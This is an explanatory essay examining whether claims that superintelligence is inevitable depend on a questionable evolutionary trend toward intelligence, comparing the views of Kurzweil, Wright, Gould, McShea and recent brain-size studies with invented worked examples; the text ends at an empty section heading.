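# Do arguments for inevitable superintelligence rest on a questionable evolutionary trend?

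## The argument from evolution to superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Some writers, the best known being the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think its arrival is inevitable, and they base this partly on the history of life. Life on Earth began with single cells, later produced animals with nervous systems, and eventually produced people who build computers. These writers think that something in evolution gives this sequence a direction, and that machines more intelligent than humans are the next stage.

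The biological part of the case is weak. The most intelligent animals alive today are almost certainly more intelligent than any that lived 500 million years ago, but such a rise can happen without a general evolutionary drive toward intelligence, and measurements of mammal brains show a sustained increase in only a few groups. This does not make superintelligence unlikely, because arguments about what engineers can build and how fast AI is improving don't depend on an evolutionary drive, and they have better evidence behind them. They support the claim that very capable AI is possible, perhaps likely. Calling superintelligence inevitable requires a further claim about human choices, and the history of life provides little evidence about those.

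### The premises

The inherent-drive argument holds that evolution itself pushes toward more intelligence, so superintelligence must follow. Its proponents seldom set it out step by step, but it needs five premises:

1. Intelligence has risen over the history of life.
2. The rise has a general cause within evolution.
3. That cause also acts on technology.
4. It will carry intelligence past the human level.
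5. Nothing can stop it.

The evidence for some kind of rise in intelligence is fairly good. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023), a study of when intelligent animals evolved, cites long-term increases in the average and maximum relative brain size of birds, mammals and vertebrates as a whole. However, writers' choice of milestones can make the rise look steady or accelerating.

Whether the rise has a general cause is much more contested. A chapter in *Life In The Universe*, a NASA volume on the prospects for life elsewhere, rejected any "élan intelligent", or drive toward intelligence, in evolution. It followed the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who recognised only one universal trend, the tendency of life to expand into whatever space it can live in. By contrast, *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence* (Rospars, 2013) reviewed measurements of body size, biological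 organisation and brains and concluded that evolutionary trends are both real and general. A more recent test supports the sceptics, at least for mammals. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) analysed about 1,500 species and found a trend toward larger relative brain size in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. If a cause were at work throughout evolution, the trend ought to appear in more orders. The disadvantages of large brains also matter, as do the number of lineages that evolved high intelligence independently and the fact that only a planet with intelligent observers has anyone to ask the question.

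The step from biology to technology needs its own defence, because engineers choose designs deliberately and can copy a good idea from one product into an unrelated one. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. It criticises the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish traits in them. Even if Hendrycks is right, this would do little to support the inherent-drive argument, because selection for selfishness is not a drive toward intelligence, and Hendrycks thinks people can and should counteract it. He also argues that thinkers who welcome an AI takeover as natural or inevitable confuse evolution with progress.

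Engineering experience and the record of AI performance are the relevant evidence for the claim that intelligence will rise past the human level. Fossils cannot settle it, since the biological record contains no species above that level. The claim that nothing can stop the rise depends on how technologies have developed, including those that societies delayed or gave up. That claim would remain doubtful even if all the biology were sound, because people can block natural tendencies, as they do when they dam rivers.

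### Maximum, average and minimum

"Intelligence has risen" can mean that the most intelligent species is more intelligent than before, that the average species is, or that even the least intelligent species is. One of these can be true while another is false. The species and scale in the table below are invented, and a score of 1 is the lowest a working organism can have.

| Period | Scores of the species alive | Minimum | Commonest | Average | Maximum |
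|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Late | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 9 |

The maximum score more than quadruples, while the most common score stays the same. The average nearly doubles, but only because a few high scorers raise it.

The table counts every species equally, so a rare ape affects the average as much as an abundant bacterium. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes weighting by biomass, the total mass of living material. If species *i* has biomass *B*ᵢ and intelligence *C*ᵢ, the weighted average is the sum of the products *B*ᵢ*C*ᵢ divided by the sum of the *B*ᵢ. Suppose that in the late period the seven species with a score of 1 make up 95 percent of the biomass and the other five make up 1 percent each. The weighted average is then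 0.95 + 0.01 × (2 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 9), or 1.16. If the early species all had equal biomass, their weighted average was 1.2, so by this measure average intelligence has fallen slightly.

Belikov thinks that both the maximum and the biomass-weighted average are rising in the real biosphere. His main evidence is that eusocial insects, such as ants and termites, which live in colonies with a division of labour, make up about half of insect biomass but only about 2 percent of insect species, and that large colonies are a fairly recent development. This shows that colonial life has done very well, but it is relevant to intelligence only if a colony's division of labour counts as intelligence, and it concerns only one class of animals. Belikov gives the formula but no historical values for it.

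Superintelligence would be a new maximum in intelligence, and a single lineage is enough to reach it, so a defender of the inherent-drive argument might reply that only the maximum matters. But the argument is also meant to explain why the maximum rose and why it will keep rising, and to assess that explanation we have to look at the other species too.

### Passive and driven trends

Biologists who study long-term change separate two ways in which such a rise can come about.

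A passive trend is a rise in a trait's average or maximum value within a group, without a general bias toward increase. It occurs when lineages start near a lower limit, the least value the trait can have in a working organism, and so have room to spread only upward.

A driven trend is a rise that happens because change in most lineages is biased upward. The whole distribution then tends to shift upward, and its most common value and minimum usually rise too.

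The invented species above look like a passive trend. A trend can be passive even when natural selection acts strongly on every lineage, raising intelligence in some and lowering it in others, as long as the changes have no common direction. A trend can also be driven within one group and absent in its relatives, which is roughly what Venditti and colleagues found when they compared primates with most other mammals.

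*Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of large-scale evolutionary patterns, describes a once-common habit of mistaking the leading edge of an undirected spread for a trend, an error that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould emphasised. A history of life that runs from bacteria to fish to apes to humans follows this leading edge and omits almost everything else that was alive at each stage.

If a driven trend produced human intelligence, and the same forces are still at work, there is some reason to expect intelligence to keep increasing. If the trend was passive, a lineage far from the lower limit is about as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. The maximum intelligence across all lineages may well keep rising, because more lineages will have had more time to vary. But no particular lineage has to become more intelligent, and there is no driving force that could carry over to machines.

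### Proxies for intelligence

Testing any of this requires a measure of intelligence that works across species. Researchers have no direct measure, so they rely on relative brain size, neuron counts and behaviour.

Relative brain size compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body mass. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, EQ = *E*ₐ/*E*ₑ, where *E*ₐ is the actual brain mass and *E*ₑ the expected one. An animal with an EQ of 2 has a brain twice the expected mass. Mussini gives values of 4 to 5 for dolphins and about 0.2 for *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants. The measure's great advantage is that it works on fossils, since a skull preserves the approximate size of the brain.

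The encephalization quotient (EQ), the ratio of actual to expected brain size, has two weaknesses. First, it can rise because the body shrank. The extinct Sicilian dwarf elephant had an EQ of around 4, similar to that of dolphins, and it is unclear how much of that reflects a minimum size below which an elephant's brain stops working properly. Second, EQ depends on how expected brain size is calculated. Researchers have traditionally used a power law, *E*ₑ = *aM*ᵇ, where *M* is body mass and *a* and *b* are constants, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Venditti and colleagues found that the true relationship in mammals is curved, with brain size changing about 44 percent less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A straight line therefore overestimates the expected brain size of very large mammals, which makes their EQ misleadingly low.

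Brain size predicts some abilities, but which measure of size predicts them varies with the test and the group of animals. According to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of tests in which an animal must hold back an impulsive response, relative brain size predicted problem-solving success across 39 carnivore species. Among primates, though, absolute brain volume was associated with better self-control. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* reanalysed memory tests on 41 primate species and found a significant effect of brain size, although the memory scores were quite variable.

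Counting neurons avoids the problem that brains of equal mass can contain very different numbers of cells. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* argues for counting neurons in the cerebral cortex. Crows and their relatives perform about as well as much larger-brained primates on some tests, and they have similar numbers of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. But neuron numbers also follow body size closely, as Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. Body mass explains 78 to 82 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and 60 percent among birds. Despite their abilities, humans and ravens have about as many neurons as expected for a primate or a songbird of their size. Caspar and colleagues regard neuron number as one factor among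 many.

Neuron counts for extinct animals are close to guesswork. *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* estimated the number of neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex*, with ranges spanning orders of magnitude. The estimates depended heavily on whether the calculation treated the animal as a bird or a reptile.

Behaviour is often the most direct evidence of intelligence in living animals, but an animal's performance on an intelligence test also depends on its body. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, give an example from human infants. Babies who fail a classic test of whether they understand that a hidden object still exists may pass if the experimenter attaches weights to their arms or stands them upright. Such effects make it much harder to compare species with very different bodies,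 such as octopuses and crows. Extinct species also left very little evidence of their behaviour.

Barton and Barrett go further and deny that intelligence is a single quantity by which species can be ranked. They suspect that researchers have inherited the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top. They observe that biologists call crows "feathered apes" but never ask whether apes are wingless crows. If they are right, "intelligence has risen" has no clear meaning for life as a whole. Even if they are wrong, the inherent-drive argument has a measurement problem. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* notes that the links between brain size, neuron number and cognitive ability weaken as the comparison takes in more diverse animals. Brain size and neuron number are therefore most reliable as proxies among close relatives, but the argument requires a scale that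 runs from microbes to humans to machines, which have no brain mass to measure.

### Three arguments that do not need a drive

Writers often mix the inherent-drive argument with others that reach a similar conclusion by a different route.

- The **feasibility argument** says that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can produce it too. It uses evolution as proof that the thing can exist, and does not require any trend.
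- The **fixed-path argument** says that physical limits and economic incentives determine which technologies appear, whatever anyone chooses.
- The **measured-trend argument** says that recorded growth in AI inputs, such as computing power, and in AI abilities will continue far enough to produce transformative AI. That term means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which it might do without being superintelligent.

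An objection to one of these arguments may not affect the others. If the rise of animal intelligence turned out to be entirely passive, the inherent-drive argument would lose its second premise, but AI developers' measurements of their own systems would not change. The feasibility argument would also survive, though it is open to a different biological objection. If human intelligence took extraordinary luck, evolution's success would be weaker evidence of how hard it is to create intelligence.

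### Possible, likely and inevitable

Superintelligence is possible if no law of nature rules it out and some sequence of achievable steps leads to it. It is likely if, given everything we now know, it will probably happen. It is inevitable only if it will happen regardless of what people choose to do or what accidents occur.

Biologists who think intelligence evolves readily tend to stop well short of claiming that superintelligence is inevitable. Rospars concludes that there is no compelling reason to think the evolution of intelligence on other planets is exceedingly improbable. Mussini goes further, arguing that humans are unlikely to be the last species on Earth capable of building a technological civilisation, but he bases this largely on the growing number of lineages over time, not on a drive toward intelligence. Both claims are about what is probable in animal evolution.

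Inevitability is even harder to establish when an argument needs several premises to be true. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises of the inherent-drive argument an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Superintelligence could still be much more likely than that, because other arguments may support it, but this argument would support it far less than its confident tone suggests.

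Even a very high probability falls short of inevitability. A forecaster might give superintelligence a 95 percent chance of arriving this century because no government seems willing to prevent it. The forecast would have to change if governments became more willing to do so.

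## The case that evolution tends toward greater intelligence

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sets out the best-known version of the inherent-drive argument. Other writers have proposed more specific mechanisms, such as arms races between predators and prey, and several of these probably favour intelligence in some animals. It is much harder to show that any of them acts across life as a whole.

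### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that evolution speeds itself up because each stage uses the better methods produced by the last. DNA gave life a reliable record of what had worked. The body plans that appeared in the Cambrian explosion, a burst of animal evolution more than 500 million years ago, let organs such as the brain evolve more quickly. Eventually a species with hands and rational thought began to make tools, and each generation of tools helped to make the next. Engineers now use computers to design better computers.

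In the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, a chapter from his 2005 book, Kurzweil defines the law of accelerating returns as "the inherent acceleration of the rate of evolution", with technology as a continuation of that evolution.

Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop: as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. Any single method eventually levels off, but a new one then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil answers the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it did for rabbits in Australia, by arguing that evolution draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings. He doesn't expect either to run short this century.

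He also gives a mathematical model for computing. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up learning, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. (The formula he prints for this second case has *t*² in the exponent, which is slower than that, but his assumptions do lead to the result he claims.)

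The predicted growth depends heavily on the assumption that doubling knowledge doubles the rate of discovery. If discoveries instead get harder to make, so that the rate rises only with the square root of *W*, then without rising spending, knowledge grows roughly as the square of time, far slower than an exponential.

The model's variables are computers, knowledge and money, so it also contains no biology. Kurzweil does say that the "order" of living things increases. By order he means how well the information in a process fits its purpose, which in evolution is survival. A bacterium that becomes better at withstanding heat has gained order in this sense without becoming more intelligent. So even if the law holds for life, it predicts that organisms get better at surviving at an increasing rate, and that intelligence rises only where it helps them survive. His evidence for the acceleration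 is a series of milestones, and a different selection of milestones might not show it.

Biology gives some support to the idea that evolution builds on its own products. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes how, once the core processes that build a body exist, small genetic changes in their regulation can put them to new uses. Evolution then builds on the new combinations. This is a plausible reason for complex forms to appear faster later on, and it could apply to any lineage with such processes. But it does not favour brains in particular, and changes in development also caused snakes to lose their legs and cavefish to lose their eyes.

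Kurzweil writes of "the inevitable emergence of computers that match and ultimately vastly exceed" the abilities of the human brain, and thinks a computer that reaches the human level will "necessarily soar past it". He denies that he bases this on destiny. "The primary force driving technology is economic imperative," he writes, citing his own speech-recognition company as an example. Customers would pay perhaps a quarter of the current price for the previous version of its software, and the company couldn't even give away the version before that. He says we would have to repeal capitalism to stop the progression.

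The fixed-path argument would be just as strong if animal intelligence had shown no trend. Kurzweil himself thinks biological intelligence is now, for practical purposes, "at a standstill".

### Arms races

The journalist Robert Wright (1999) makes a more biological case in an essay against Gould's view that the rise in complexity was undirected. He argues that natural selection increases complexity more often than it decreases it. He is therefore defending a driven trend, and he insists that ordinary natural selection can produce it without any mystical force.

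Wright's main mechanism for this trend is the arms race. The bombardier beetle stores a chemical mix and a catalyst in separate compartments and combines them to spray attackers with scalding liquid. Skunks and one species of mouse have evolved ways of making the beetle spray harmlessly before they eat it. An improvement on one side makes an improvement on the other worthwhile. Wright counts the beetle's weapon as a small gain in intelligence because aiming a spray takes some information processing.

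He then argues more generally that organisms mostly have to deal with other organisms. If those have become more complex on average, even if only by chance at first, then species that adapt to them are adapting to an environment that keeps getting more complex. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of the environment as mainly weather and sea level. But the best way to adapt to a complex environment is sometimes to become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, live inside some of the most complex organisms on Earth and have lost their digestive tracts.

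If arms races raise intelligence, it should rise on both sides of a contest and stay much the same where there is no contest. Wright cites Harry Jerison's measurements of fossil animals' brains. Over tens of millions of years, relative brain size grew in North American carnivores and in the herbivores they hunted, but hardly at all in comparable South American herbivores, which Wright says faced no predators. This is suggestive, though South America did have predators of its own, including large flightless birds. The more recent mammal study by Venditti and colleagues only partly fits the prediction. They found a sustained increase in relative brain size in carnivores and rodents, but not in hoofed mammals, which carnivores have hunted for just as long.

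Arms races are common, but animals also fight them with speed, armour and poison. Intelligence should increase only when outwitting the other side works better than these. *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders in their own webs, is a good candidate. Belikov describes how it imitates the vibrations of a trapped insect to lure its prey, takes detours that hide the target from view, and learns by trial and error to hunt species it has never met. It does this with about 100,000 neurons, roughly a tenth as many as a bumblebee. A starfish that eats mussels would gain little from such abilities.

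### Social competition

Competition within a species can also drive an arms race. Male chimpanzees form coalitions to gain rank, and the winners get more access to mates. If the more cunning males leave more offspring, the next generation is more cunning on average, and a male then needs even more cunning to gain rank. This can continue without any change in climate or predators, and Wright sees no clear reason why it should stop.

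His other examples are bottlenose dolphins, whose coalitions ally with one another, and vampire bats, which give blood to hungry companions and expect the favour to be returned. Vampire bats have larger forebrains than other bats. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes a related argument. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which hosted a talk by him, he thinks that animals that model one another's behaviour can cooperate more, and that this can set off "intelligence explosions" in highly social species. He points to the relationship between troop size and brain size.

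The social intelligence hypothesis predicts that intelligence rises where individuals recognise each other, remember past dealings and gain from managing their relationships well. Most animals don't live like that. A herring in a shoal has thousands of companions but no alliances to manage. Octopuses are a problem for the theory because they are mostly solitary yet among the most intelligent invertebrates.

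### Learning that opens new niches

A third kind of feedback starts when an animal learns to do something new. Suppose some members of a species learn to crack nuts. They now have food that others can't reach, and in this new niche their survival depends more on their ability to learn. Selection therefore favours better learners, which are more likely to discover the next source of food.

Wright argues that culture made this feedback much stronger in humans. People who were good at using tools and traditions had more children, which spread the genes that helped them learn. Their descendants built a richer culture, in which learning was an even greater advantage. He thinks the process may have gathered momentum with the first stone tools, more than two million years ago, when our ancestors' brains were about half the size of ours.

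This mechanism should produce acceleration only in a lineage whose members already learn well and can pick up skills from each other. Belikov roughly ranks types of learning, from habituation, in which an animal stops reacting to something harmless, through conditioning and flexible problem-solving to culture that accumulates over generations. Insects and spiders show some of the flexible kinds. Bumblebees, for example, roll small balls with no reward. The early steps are therefore widespread and probably old, while humans are the only clear case of a species that has reached the last one. If learning reliably created a demand for more learning, many more lineages should have reached the later steps by now, so the feedback must stall in most lineages.

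Wright's answer to this starts from the foundations of human intelligence, such as tool use, the exchange of favours and coalitions, which exist in simple forms in many different animals. As evolution produces more species, he argues, one of them was likely to combine these traits eventually. This may well be true, but the argument relies on the number of attempts rather than on feedback in the typical lineage, so it would work even if the trend were entirely passive.

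### Small units that combine into larger ones

Biologists use the term "major transitions" for the occasions when separate living things joined to form a larger unit. Bacteria merged into complex cells, cells formed animals and plants, and some animals formed colonies. The theorist John Stewart thinks these events give evolution a direction. In the abstract of a 2014 paper, reproduced in New Savanna's *Does Evolution Have a Direction?* (2014), he identifies two great trends. Life diversifies into new environments, and living things integrate into cooperative groups that become the units of the next level.

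In *A Wider Perspective on Evolution*, Stewart says this happens because cooperative organisations can be more successful than isolated individuals. Corning and Szathmáry (2015) give a similar explanation in Darwinian terms. They call it an "economic" theory, in which natural selection favours combinations because of synergy, the benefits that parts produce together. Agüera y Arcas puts more weight on merging itself. Complexity Digest's *Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by his team at Google in which digital life arose in a random simulated world as small self-copying programs merged into progressively bigger ones.

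In *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?*, Fields and Levin (2020) make the boldest prediction. They expect evolution to repeat the major transitions across a wide range of starting points and conditions, because each transition reduces an organism's uncertainty about its environment.

None of these theories requires every lineage to follow the trend, and most have not, since bacteria are still everywhere. Stewart wrote his essay to answer critics who made this point about bacteria, frogs and fish. A reply on the website Integral World quotes him as saying that the trajectory will "often be masked by meandering, halting and back-tracking". Its author objects that integration is just one of the directions evolution has taken, though perhaps a more sustainable one than others. The objection seems right. If the theory allows for halts and reversals, Stewart needs to say how many would count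 against it.

A larger unit also need not be more intelligent. An oak tree is made of billions of cooperating cells but has no neurons. The transition to many-celled life made brains possible, but plants and fungi made that transition independently without evolving brains. To support the inherent-drive argument, major transitions would have to lead regularly to more intelligence, and so far only some have.

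### Belikov's evolutionary trend hypothesis

Belikov claims that both the maximum and the biomass-weighted average of intelligence have risen across the biosphere. He calls this the "evolutionary trend hypothesis," and it is more measurable than most such claims.

The answer can depend heavily on which organisms are included in the sum. In an invented example, microbes have a constant biomass of 80 and a constant intelligence of 1. Animals have a constant biomass of 2, and their intelligence doubles from 10 to 20. Plants also have an intelligence of 1, but their biomass grows from 100 to 450 as they spread over the land.

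| Groups counted | Early average | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | 20 |
| Animals and microbes | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Animals, microbes and plants | 1.10 | 1.07 |

The last figure is (2 × 20 + 80 × 1 + 450 × 1) / 532. The same history can therefore show intelligence doubling, rising by a fifth or falling slightly. If plants score 0 instead of 1, the bottom row falls much more steeply, from 0.55 to 0.23. Belikov writes of total biomass and the whole biosphere, which suggests that plants and microbes should count. Plants outweigh animals many times over, so animal intelligence would have to change enormously to affect the result much.

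His evidence comes from a much narrower group, the eusocial insects. For their large share of insect biomass, he cites E. O. Wilson's 1971 book *The Insect Societies*, so the estimate is more than fifty years old. It also covers only one point in time, so it can't show a trend. For change over time, he cites research on the increasing prevalence of ants and termites after the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs, along with evidence that larger colonies have more division of labour.

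Together these make a reasonable case that complex insect societies have become more common. Whether that raises the average depends on what counts as one unit, which Belikov allows to be a cell, an organism or a colony. A large colony with many specialised workers might get a high score as a single unit. But if each ant is a unit, a worker that does one job all its life might score lower than a solitary wasp that has to hunt, navigate and build a nest. The same growth in ant biomass could then lower the average. Belikov describes the insect evidence in terms of "complex adaptive organization", which is broader than intelligence.

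The cause he suggests is modest too. Some species happen to specialise in surviving by intelligence, and arms races then make them more intelligent. That would produce driven trends in a few lineages, and which ones would be a matter of chance. We would expect the upper bound on intelligence to rise under such a process, but also under a passive trend.

### Evolution and machine learning as one process

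Even if animals do tend to evolve greater intelligence, this would matter for AI only if the tendency carried over to machines. Several recent works claim that it does, arguing that evolution and machine learning are fundamentally the same process. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) draws on Richard Dawkins's idea of universal Darwinism, which holds that Darwinian evolution occurs wherever things copy themselves, vary and undergo selection. Since programs can do all three, the paper treats evolution as an algorithm that runs on computers as well as in cells. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that Agüera y Arcas extends his theory of merging organisms to AI models, which he thinks also form cooperative relationships and grow more complex.

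In Rozenshtein and Wright's *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning* (2026), a podcast interview about his new book, Wright says that training a neural network plays the role of both evolution and individual learning. A child learns English with a brain that natural selection has equipped for language. A network starts without that equipment and has to develop it while learning to predict the next piece of text. Networks trained to recognise images likewise developed filters that detect edges, similar to cells in the human visual system, although nobody programmed them to. Wright sees no limit in principle to the mental machinery networks could reproduce this way, given the right data.

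The edge detectors are good evidence that a very different process can arrive at some of evolution's solutions. This considerably strengthens the feasibility argument. It does less to support the inherent-drive argument, because engineers chose the networks' tasks and supplied their data. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* treats this as a basic difference between nature and ordinary AI, since evolution produced intelligence without a set objective. Even if evolution is an algorithm that can run anywhere, proponents still have to show that it favours intelligence, since on Earth it also produced unintelligent organisms such as moss.

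Evolution and machine learning may also build on earlier results in different ways. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that a neural network trained on a new task often loses what it learned before, unless the training also includes the old examples. Evolution tends to keep and reuse its core processes, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* calls evolution's pattern of progress "entirely different" from that of current machine learning. AI has still kept improving quickly, which suggests that its progress doesn't depend on closely resembling evolution.

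*The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) is the most sweeping of these works and one of the most cautious. It describes everything from the Big Bang to AI in the language of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. Singh and colleagues don't claim that their account yields predictions across all these scales, and they leave open whether universes like ours generally produce a combination of biological and artificial intelligence or whether it is the result of a finely tuned accident.

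### Who claims a tendency and who claims a certainty

Most people who argue that evolution has a direction claim only a tendency. Belikov writes that evolution "may" increase the prevalence of complex organisation. Fields and Levin describe what to expect over a wide range of conditions, which allows for conditions where it doesn't happen.

In *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), the introduction to his book *Nonzero*, Wright argues that evolution and human history both produce more and more situations in which the parties can gain by cooperating. In his view, this made highly intelligent life, and then a global society, very likely. He calls this "destiny", by which he does not mean "literally inevitable". A poppy seed's destiny is to become a poppy, he writes, even though some seeds end up on bagels. Similarly, humanity could still blow up the world.

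Kurzweil goes further, as does the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton suggests seeing AI as an "inevitable next big step" in the history of the cosmos and concludes that people should embrace it with courage and pride. The abstract gives no biological mechanism to justify the word "inevitable". Even if AI were inevitable, it wouldn't follow that people should embrace it, since many inevitable things are bad.

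Wright also sees AI as the product of an evolutionary force, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In the interview, Rozenshtein and Wright discuss how competition between AI companies, their customers and nations pushes the technology forward, and Wright warns that it could get out of control. He considers a race to superintelligence dangerously destabilising and wants international governance to deal with it, which would be pointless if he thought the outcome was already settled.

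## The case that the rise is random spread from a simple start

Gould, whose view Wright was attacking, thought the rise in complexity was a passive trend. His argument is about complexity in general, but it applies just as well to intelligence.

### The left wall

In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, published two years before his book on the subject, Gould argued that life began close to the lower limit of complexity, which he called the "left wall". Lineages have since moved both toward the wall and away from it. Those that become simpler attract little attention because many species are already simple. People notice a lineage that becomes more complex than anything before it, because it extends the range of life's complexity.

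Most living things have remained simple. Counted by cells, bacteria were the most common form of life 3.5 billion years ago and still are, and they live in more environments and use a wider range of chemistry than any other group. Plants come first by weight, but this makes little difference for intelligence, since neither group has neurons. Gould adds that life remained almost entirely single-celled for the first five sixths of its history, which is odd if something was steadily pushing it toward complexity. He admits that a shortage of oxygen could explain the delay.

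He also objects to the usual story of progress because the creatures in it don't form a line of descent. A typical list runs from the first complex cell through jellyfish, trilobites, fish and dinosaurs to humans. But trilobites did not give rise to fish, and dinosaurs did not give rise to mammals. Like a table of world records in running, the list shows only successive extremes, so it is weak evidence of how most organisms changed.

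The same mistake occurs on a smaller scale with horses, which museums have long displayed as growing steadily from a small animal to a large one. Gregory (2008) reports in *Evolutionary Trends* that horses weighed between 10 and 50 kilograms for about 35 million years, with no significant change in size. Over the past 20 million years, some lineages grew, others stayed the same and others shrank. Only the large genus *Equus* survives. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, hardly anyone would talk about a trend toward large horses.

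In *Full House* (1996), Gould extends this argument to trends of all kinds, with baseball as his other main example. Seven players reached a batting average of .400 (four hits in ten official attempts) between 1900 and 1930, but nobody has since 1941. Gould argues that this is because the standard of play rose and the gap between the best batters and the rest narrowed, not because batters got worse. In the history of life, the gap between the most complex organisms and the rest widened, and extreme complexity appeared. In both cases, the extreme is a poor guide to how the typical member changed.

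### A random walk with numbers

Gould compares evolution to a drunk on a pavement between a wall and a road. The drunk is equally likely to stagger either way, but he can't go through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the road.

Suppose 1,000 lineages start with a complexity of zero. At each step, every lineage moves one unit up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. Without that limit, their positions would follow a bell curve around the starting point, as a Science News article on random walks explains, with a standard deviation of √*t* after *t* steps. The limit folds the lower half of the curve onto the upper half, giving an average of √(2*t*/π). Between step 100 and step 400, the average rises from about 8 to 16 and the most complex lineage typically goes from about 34 to 68, even though lineages above zero are as likely to move down as up.

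With an upward bias of 0.2 per step, 60 percent of steps go up and 40 percent go down. After 400 steps, the distribution is centred near 80, with a standard deviation of about 20. The table gives the approximate number of lineages at each level.

| Complexity | No bias, 100 steps | No bias, 400 steps | Bias of 0.2, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 940 | 660 | fewer than 1 |
| 20–39 | 60 | 290 | 10 |
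| 40–59 | 0 | 50 | 110 |
| 60–79 | 0 | 3 | 310 |
| 80 and above | 0 | 0 | 570 |

The average and the maximum rise with or without the bias, so a rise in either doesn't show that a bias exists. The bottom of the distribution is more informative. Without the bias, about two thirds of the lineages are still below 20 after 400 steps. With it, even the lowest of the 1,000 lineages is usually around 20, leaving the levels near the limit empty.

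The bias also makes any one lineage likely to rise. A lineage at 40 will probably be near 60 after 100 steps, with only about a 2 percent chance of having fallen. Without the bias, it would be as likely to have fallen as risen.

Random spread also slows down, since the average doubles only when the number of steps quadruples. If the evolution of intelligence did accelerate, as Kurzweil believes, this simple model can't explain it. Adding lineages raises the leader's position surprisingly little. With a million lineages instead of 1,000, the leader would be at about 100 after 400 steps instead of 68.

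A weak bias is much harder to detect. If the bias per step is *b*, the upward shift after *t* steps is *bt*, while the random spread is about √*t*. The shift overtakes the spread only after about 1/*b*² steps, which is 25 steps for a bias of 0.2 but 2,500 for a bias of 0.02. The number of steps that life has had depends on the trait. In *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond cites a time of 10 to 100 million years for an increase in "nestedness", the levels of organisation that run from simple cells to colonies. At that rate, four billion years contain only 40 to 400 steps. The abundance of bacteria is therefore good evidence against a strong bias in every lineage, but it can't rule out a weak one.

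### McShea's theory of trends

The biologist Daniel McShea gave the distinction between passive and driven trends its standard form in 1994. As Gregory explains it, a trend is driven if much the same forces act on most lineages in a group, and passive if the forces push in different directions or act on only some lineages. The lower limit in the model fits the passive case because it turns back only the lineages that reach it.

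Gregory compares a driven trend to iron filings moving toward a magnet, and a passive trend to particles spreading out from a crowded area. Each particle's path has definite causes, but the particles have no common direction.

McShea applied the distinction to primate intelligence, and argued that only a driven trend would justify expecting further increases in a species like ours.

Biologists can test whether a rise in complexity reflects random spread or a bias toward complexity by checking whether the minimum rises, or by comparing ancestors with their descendants. Gould cited two early studies, one of mammal backbones and one of the shells of extinct ammonites, that found no such bias.

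### Passive at one scale, driven at another

Whether a trend is driven or passive also depends on which group one looks at. Suppose 900 of the lineages in the model take unbiased steps, while the other 100 have an upward bias of 0.2. After 400 steps the overall average is about 22 instead of 16, and most lineages are still fairly near the limit. The trend is driven within the group of 100 but passive across all 1,000 lineages, because only some of them are biased. This roughly matches what Venditti and colleagues found in mammals.

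Conversely, the minimum for a whole collection of species can rise, as in a driven trend, even if no group within it has an upward bias. This could happen if species in each group spread passively from that group's own lower limit, while newer groups start from higher limits and older groups die out.

Asking whether the trend toward intelligence is passive or driven makes little sense unless we specify a group of organisms. A drive within primates might explain why humans are intelligent, but the inherent-drive argument requires a drive in evolution generally, because that drive has to carry over to machines.

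### Where natural selection comes in

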